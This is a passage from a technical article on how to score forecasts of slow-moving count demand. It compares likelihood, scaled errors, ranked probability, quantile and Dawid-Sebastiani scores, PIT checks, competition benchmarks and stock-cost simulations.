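| Separate rates with a fixed prior | 0.530 | 0.324 |
| Separate rates with a prior learned from all routes | 0.525 | 0.316 |

Estimating each route separately gives the best MAE and the worst NLL. If a route had no bookings in its 14-day history, this method forecasts zero. Gudavadze calls the result "not a contradiction", because the NLL penalises this overconfidence and the MAE can reward it.

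The exact NLL of 0.731 shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it depends on the small positive number that the study substituted for rates of zero to avoid infinite scores. The first booking scores about 14 nats if that number is one in a million and about 21 if it is one in a billion. The MAE again rewards forecasts of zero. Routes averaged about 0.225 bookings a day, so forecasting zero everywhere would have had an MAE of about 0.225, lower than any method in the table.

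The same study also found the pattern seen with Chapados's two versions of exponential smoothing. When bookings were strongly overdispersed, widening the predictive distribution improved the NLL from 0.552 to 0.529 and left the MAE unchanged at 0.342.

Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, found a similar conflict when they tested whether related series should share information. In simulations where they knew the correct grouping of the series, using it improved likelihood-based scores but worsened MAE. On real data, a forecast of zero had the lowest MAE in three of their five collections of series. Like Chapados, they seem to have scored forecast means with an absolute error, so some of the conflict comes from that mismatch.

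An apparent conflict between likelihood and squared error is less convincing. In *Analyzing count data using a time series model*, Deb (2021) fitted several models to daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., which averaged about 4,500. On the fitting data, the GLARMA model had a lower root mean squared error than the ACP model (724 against 770), but its log-likelihood was below −1,000,000, compared with −52,064 for ACP. A Poisson model with errors of this size should have a negative log-likelihood of around 60 to 70 nats a day, or about 40,000 to 45,000 over the fitting period. That is close to ACP's figure but far from GLARMA's, so the software may have calculated something different for GLARMA.

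In recent work, the two scaled errors still rank forecasts differently. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a general-purpose forecasting model from Google, on simulated intermittent demand. TimesFM-3 beat all six rivals on MASE for every length of history, with errors typically 18% to 30% lower. But Croston's method and its variants had lower RMSSEs, 0.694 to 0.769 compared with 0.774 to 0.806 for TimesFM-3. The simulated demand was independent over time, so a sophisticated model had few patterns to find, and a constant forecast equal to the mean should have an RMSSE of about 0.71. TimesFM-3 probably won on MASE because its forecasts were closer to the median. *Foundation or Formula?* concludes that the model has no advantage on this kind of demand.

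On PARTS, the scaled MSE barely separated the methods, but on other data the absolute error can fail to separate them. In Damato and colleagues' experiment on Royal Air Force parts, seven of the eleven methods tied at 0.316 on the scaled absolute error of the median, presumably because they nearly always forecast a median of zero. One of the seven, which resamples past demand, ranked tenth on RMSSE.

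## Which other scores cover what these three miss?

The negative log-likelihood can be infinite and gives no credit for near misses, while the two scaled errors depend only on the mean or median of a forecast. The ranked probability score (RPS) depends on the whole predictive distribution, stays finite and gives credit for probability placed near the observed count.

### The ranked probability score

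Let F(k) be the probability that a forecast gives to a count of k or less. RDocumentation defines the score for an observed count y as

RPS = Σ (F(k) − 1[y ≤ k])²

The sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and 1[y ≤ k] is 1 if y is at most k and 0 otherwise. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) replaces the sum with an integral, and the two scores are equal when the forecast assigns probability only to whole numbers.

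For the slow item with Poisson demand averaging 0.3, the scores are:

| Units sold | Share of periods | True distribution | Zero forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1% | 0.07 | 0 |
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.55 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 1.48 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.47 | 3 |
| Expected score | | 0.23 | 0.30 |

If a forecast puts all its probability on one count, its RPS is its absolute error, so the zero forecast's RPS is the number of units sold. But under RPS the true distribution scores better than the zero forecast, which its median could not do when scored by absolute error.

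Each term of the sum is a Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether sales will be at most k. If the true probability is G(k), the expected term is

G(k) · (1 − G(k)) + (F(k) − G(k))²

The forecaster can't change the first part, and the second is zero only when F(k) equals G(k). The RPS is therefore strictly proper as long as the mean is finite.

Suppose five units sell, and two forecasts each gave five a probability of 0.1. One split the remaining 0.9 evenly between four and six units, and the other split it evenly between zero and fifty. Both have a negative log-likelihood of 2.30, but their RPS values are 0.4 and 10.1 because the RPS also accounts for how far the forecast probability lies from the outcome.

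Simulated forecasts also cause fewer problems for the RPS than for the NLL. If four units of the slow item sell and none of 1,000 simulations produced a four, the NLL is infinite, while the RPS is about 3.5, nearly the same as for the exact distribution.

Held and Meyer call the RPS an attractive alternative because it is less sensitive to extreme observations. In the month when 24 units sold and all three forecasters had expected one, the normal, Poisson and negative binomial forecasts had NLLs of 265, 56 and 12, but CRPS values of 22.4, 22.5 and 22.3. One unusual month can no longer decide which forecaster wins, but the forecaster who allowed for large orders also gains very little.

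This is a weakness for stock control. Kolassa's two forecasts with mean 0.4 are a negative binomial and a Poisson. If the negative binomial is true, its expected RPS is 0.350 and the Poisson's is 0.371, only 6% worse. About 84% of that gap comes from the probability of zero, whereas nearly three-quarters of the NLL gap came from counts above three.

The two scores also differ in how they penalise a wrong spread. If the outcome is normal with standard deviation 1, a forecast with half that standard deviation adds 0.046 to the expected CRPS, and one with double adds 0.092, although Bosse and colleagues describe the CRPS as penalising overconfidence and underconfidence similarly. The NLL penalises the narrower forecast more, by 0.81 compared with 0.32 for the wider one.

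*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) rescored the published forecasts of the 50 best teams in the M5 competition's uncertainty contest. The logarithmic score favoured teams with higher-variance forecasts, while the CRPS favoured teams with lower-variance forecasts.

### Scaling the RPS

The RPS is in units of demand, so it grows with the size of the counts. A perfect forecast has an expected RPS of 0.23 when Poisson demand averages 0.3, and 5.6 when it averages 100. Like absolute errors, RPS values therefore need scaling before they are averaged over many products.

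The in-sample error of the naive forecast is a particularly good scale for the RPS. The expected RPS of the true distribution is half the average gap between two independent draws from it. If periods are independent and the history is long, the naive error is that same average gap. A perfect forecast then has an expected scaled RPS of 0.5, whatever the distribution of the counts, whereas the best achievable scaled MAE depends on how often the item sells. The zero forecast has a scaled RPS of 0.65 on the slow item.

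In the car-parts study, Snyder and colleagues found that the RPS one month ahead was about 10% lower for the zero forecast than for the static Poisson, and 24% lower for the best model. A proper score can still rank the zero forecast above a bad distribution. Demand for many of these parts probably fell during the test. If mean demand falls from 0.6 units a month to 0.2, a Poisson forecast with the old mean has an expected RPS of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the zero forecast.

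### Quantile scores and stock levels

A shop that decides how much to stock needs a quantile more than a mean. For a forecast f of the quantile at level q, the quantile score, also known as pinball loss, is

2q · (y − f) if y is at least f

2(1 − q) · (f − y) if y is below f

Some authors leave out the factor of 2. The expected score is lowest when f is the true quantile. At q = 0.5 the score is the absolute error.

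The quantile score translates directly into money. Suppose a shop refills the slow item before each period, loses 9 on every missed sale and pays 1 for every unit left over. The cheapest stock level is the quantile at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, which is one unit. Stocking one unit costs 1.11 per period on average, stocking two costs 1.74, and stocking none, as under the zero forecast, costs 2.70. The quantile score at 0.9 is the cost divided by five, so both rank forecasts in the same order.

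Averaging the quantile score over all levels from 0 to 1 gives the CRPS. In practice, analysts use only a few levels, many of them the nine from 0.1 to 0.9, and the choice matters a great deal for intermittent series. For the slow item, the true quantile is zero at every level up to 0.7, so only the scores at 0.8 and 0.9 can separate the true distribution from the zero forecast. If an item sells in fewer than 10% of periods, all nine quantiles are zero and the two forecasts tie.

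### A score from the mean and variance

Some suppliers of forecasts provide only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The Dawid-Sebastiani score needs nothing else:

DSS = ((y − μ)/σ)² + 2 ln σ

Apart from a constant, the Dawid–Sebastiani score is twice the NLL of a normal density with the forecast's mean μ and variance σ², but it is a proper score for counts too. If the true mean and variance are m and s², its expected value is (s² + (m − μ)²)/σ² + ln σ², which is lowest when μ = m and σ² = s².

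The Dawid-Sebastiani score therefore detects overdispersion, which the scaled errors can't. If Kolassa's negative binomial is the true distribution, its expected score is 1.18 and the Poisson's is 2.08. However, two distributions with the same mean and variance always get the same score. For the product that sells only in boxes of twelve, a negative binomial with the right mean and variance has a much worse NLL than the true distribution but the same Dawid-Sebastiani score.

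Large surprises also dominate this score, since it contains a squared error. It can't rate the zero forecast, because that forecast's variance is zero. Bosse and colleagues note that forecasters use it much less than the logarithmic score or the CRPS, and see no immediate advantage except that it is easier to compute.

### Checking where a distribution is wrong

A score alone doesn't show whether a forecast has too many zeros, too thin a tail or the wrong mean. The probability integral transform (PIT) helps identify these errors. For a continuous forecast, it is F(y), the forecast probability of a value at or below the observed one. If the forecast is right, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

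For counts, F(y) can't be evenly spread. With the true forecast for the slow item, it equals 0.741 in every period without a sale. The randomised version, which *Warped Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series of Counts* (2021) uses to test a model, draws a random number v between 0 and 1 for each period and calculates

u = F(y − 1) + v · (F(y) − F(y − 1))

with F(−1) = 0. Under the true distribution, the 74.1% of periods without a sale fill the range from 0 to 0.741 evenly, the 22.2% with one sale fill the next 0.222, and so on. Under the zero forecast, the empty periods spread over the whole range and the other 26% all land exactly at 1.

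The random draws add noise, which can matter in a short test. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a version without them. The analyst spreads each observation's weight evenly over the interval from F(y − 1) to F(y), instead of picking one point in it, and then averages over all observations, so the histogram is the same every time.

The table shows what this gives, in a long test, when a forecaster issues Kolassa's Poisson distribution but demand follows the negative binomial.

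| Range of PIT values | Share if the forecast were right | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | 60% | 71.9% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 20% | 8.0% |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 9% | 5.7% |
| 0.99 to 1 | 1% | 4.9% |

Extra periods without sales cause the surplus at the bottom, and large orders cause the surplus in the top 1%. A histogram with ten equal bars would hide the surplus at the top, because its last bar would contain 10.6% of the values, close to the correct 10%. For slow items, the analyst should look at the top few percent separately.

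According to Bosse and colleagues, a U-shaped PIT histogram means the forecasts are too narrow, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope usually means bias. They advise against formal tests of evenness in most applied work because PIT values from successive periods are often correlated.

An even histogram is also only weak evidence that a forecast is good. Suppose demand averages 0.1 units in odd months and 0.5 in even months, and a forecaster issues the same year-round distribution every month. The PIT values are evenly spread, although the forecaster has missed the pattern. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, compare many such checks. The strongest, auto-calibration, requires that whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow it. The year-round forecast passes even this check, so the analyst still needs a proper score to reward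 a forecaster who knows the pattern. Auto-calibration is difficult to test except for yes-or-no outcomes, so analysts rely on weaker checks such as the PIT.

Czado and colleagues also proposed a simpler check, the marginal calibration diagram. It compares the average forecast probability of each count with how often that count occurred. In the example above, the forecast probability of no sale is 67%, but nothing sells in 80% of periods.

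### The M5 and VIEWS contests

The M5 competition had separate contests for point forecasts and uncertainty. The point forecast contest used the RMSSE, which *The cost of ensembling* (2025) also used for product sales because it doesn't favour the median. The uncertainty contest scored nine quantiles, up to the 99.5% level, and divided each quantile score by the in-sample error of the naive forecast.

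The naive error in M5 compared each day with the day before. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) prefers the seasonal version, since retail sales usually have a strong weekly pattern. M5 also started the scaling at a product's first sale, as *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) explains. Otherwise, a long run of zeros before the product went on sale would shrink the scaling factor. The factor can still be zero if a product's only sales are identical counts on the last few days of its history.

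The single overall score combined forecasts for individual products in individual stores with forecasts of totals for departments, stores and states, which hid differences that matter to a shop. The winning team scored 0.154 and the sixth-placed team 0.162, but *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021), which describes the sixth-placed entry, reports that this team was the best at forecasting individual products in individual stores.

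The counts are even sparser in the VIEWS contest on deaths in armed conflict. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* reports that 87% of monthly counts are zero for countries and 99% for small grid cells. Teams submitted between 15 and 1,000 simulated values for each forecast. If a team had only a point forecast, the organisers drew the values from a Poisson distribution with that mean, but warned that this probably understated the uncertainty.

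The CRPS was the contest's main score. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which describes models for the same task, also reports the other two, a logarithmic score over ranges of counts and the interval score. The logarithmic score includes an adjustment, so even a perfect forecast scores 0.014 instead of 0, which implies that no team could give the correct range a probability above about 99%.

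The CRPS seems poorly suited to the contest's aim of warning about rare escalations. Suppose a region has a 1% chance of 120 deaths in a month and a 99% chance of none. Forecasting the true distribution gives an expected CRPS of 1.188, and forecasting zero deaths with certainty gives 1.200, so a correct warning improves the score by only 1%. The 90% prediction interval runs from 0 to 0 under both forecasts, so an interval score at that level would be the same for both. Of the three measures, only the logarithmic score clearly rewards the warning.

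### Benchmarks of pretrained models

Much current research concerns pretrained models, which learn from large collections of series and forecast new ones without further fitting. Their main benchmarks use a scaled absolute error and a quantile-based score. On fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues report the MASE and the scaled quantile loss, which averages the quantile score at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and divides the result by the same in-sample error as the MASE. They chose this loss because it extends the MASE to distributions and doesn't depend on the size of the counts.

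*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 97 tasks, originally scored point forecasts by percentage error, but *t₀* (2026) reports results on it by MASE and an approximate CRPS. This CRPS sums the quantile losses across all series in a dataset and divides by the sum of the actual values. *Chronos-2* (2026) points out that this version depends on the scale of each series. Suppose a dataset contained one item averaging 100 units and another averaging 0.3. If each forecast matched the item's true distribution, the second item would contribute only about 4% of the total loss.

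Papers on newer models still report these measures. In October 2026, *Timestral* set records on three benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, as measured by the MASE together with the CRPS or the scaled quantile loss.

None of these headline measures is the NLL, most likely because of the format of the forecasts. The models in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues, 2026) output only a set of quantiles for each future period. Nine quantiles don't determine the probability of selling exactly two units. To compute a logarithmic score for the M5 teams, *Asymmetric Penalties* first had to convert their quantiles into densities, which requires assumptions about the distribution between the quantiles and in the tails.

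Some pretrained models do produce full distributions. Oreshkin and colleagues mention MOIRAI, which outputs a mixture of distributions, and the original Chronos, which assigns probabilities to bins of values. But scoring the two models together would again mix densities with probabilities.

These two measures suit general benchmarks better than collections of spare parts, because a good forecast and the zero forecast score the same on both when a part sells in fewer than 10% of periods. Many of the Royal Air Force parts probably sell that rarely.

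Series with no variation need special treatment too. Shchur and colleagues warn that both of their measures can fail when the in-sample error approaches zero, though they checked that this doesn't happen in their tasks. It does happen in BOOM, a benchmark of data from monitoring computer systems. *This Time is Different* (2025), which introduced BOOM, scores the worst cases separately. These make up 663 of BOOM's 7,413 tasks, or 9%, according to *A Verifier from the Past* (2026).

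For the other tasks, BOOM adds 0.00001 to every score before taking the geometric mean, so that one perfect score doesn't reduce the whole result to zero. The result depends partly on the amount added, just as fev-bench's result depends partly on the limits it places on its ratios.

### Stock costs and service levels

For a shop or a warehouse, the most direct test is to simulate the stock decisions that follow from each forecast. The usual measures are the cost, the share of periods without a shortage (the service level) and the share of demand met from stock (the fill rate).

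Kolassa's two forecasts show how far these can differ from accuracy scores. Suppose demand follows the negative binomial, the shop refills its stock before every period, each unit left over costs 1, and each missed sale costs 99. Each forecaster then recommends stocking up to the 99% quantile.

| | Poisson forecast | Negative binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expected RPS | 0.371 | 0.350 |
| Expected NLL | 0.99 | 0.77 |
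| Recommended stock | 2 | 5 |
| Periods without a shortage | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| Share of demand met | 72% | 94% |
| Average cost per period | 12.9 | 6.9 |

The scaled MSE and scaled MAE are identical for both forecasts, and the RPS differs by 6%, but following the Poisson forecast costs 85% more. The quantile score at the 99% level also differs by 85%, because it is proportional to the cost.

Studies with real demand have found similar gaps. According to Snyder and colleagues, Eaves and Kingsman (2004) found little difference between exponential smoothing and a bias-adjusted version of Croston's method on absolute, squared and percentage errors, but the Croston version did significantly better when they simulated the average stock needed under a given safety-stock policy. In their later journal paper, Teunter and Duncan also preferred a modified Croston method after comparing target and achieved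 service levels, even though the zero forecast had beaten exponential smoothing on both error measures.

The results of simulated stock decisions depend on the ordering rule, the lead time and the assumed costs, and a mistake in any of these can favour one method. Willemain and colleagues (2004) reported that a method based on resampling past demand led to better stock decisions than exponential smoothing or Croston's method. Gardner and Koehler (2005) objected that the study had used the wrong lead-time distributions for the other two methods.

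Many researchers also lack the necessary data. Snyder and colleagues agreed that stock measures are the better standard, but they didn't know the costs or lead times of their car parts, so they scored the predictive distributions instead.
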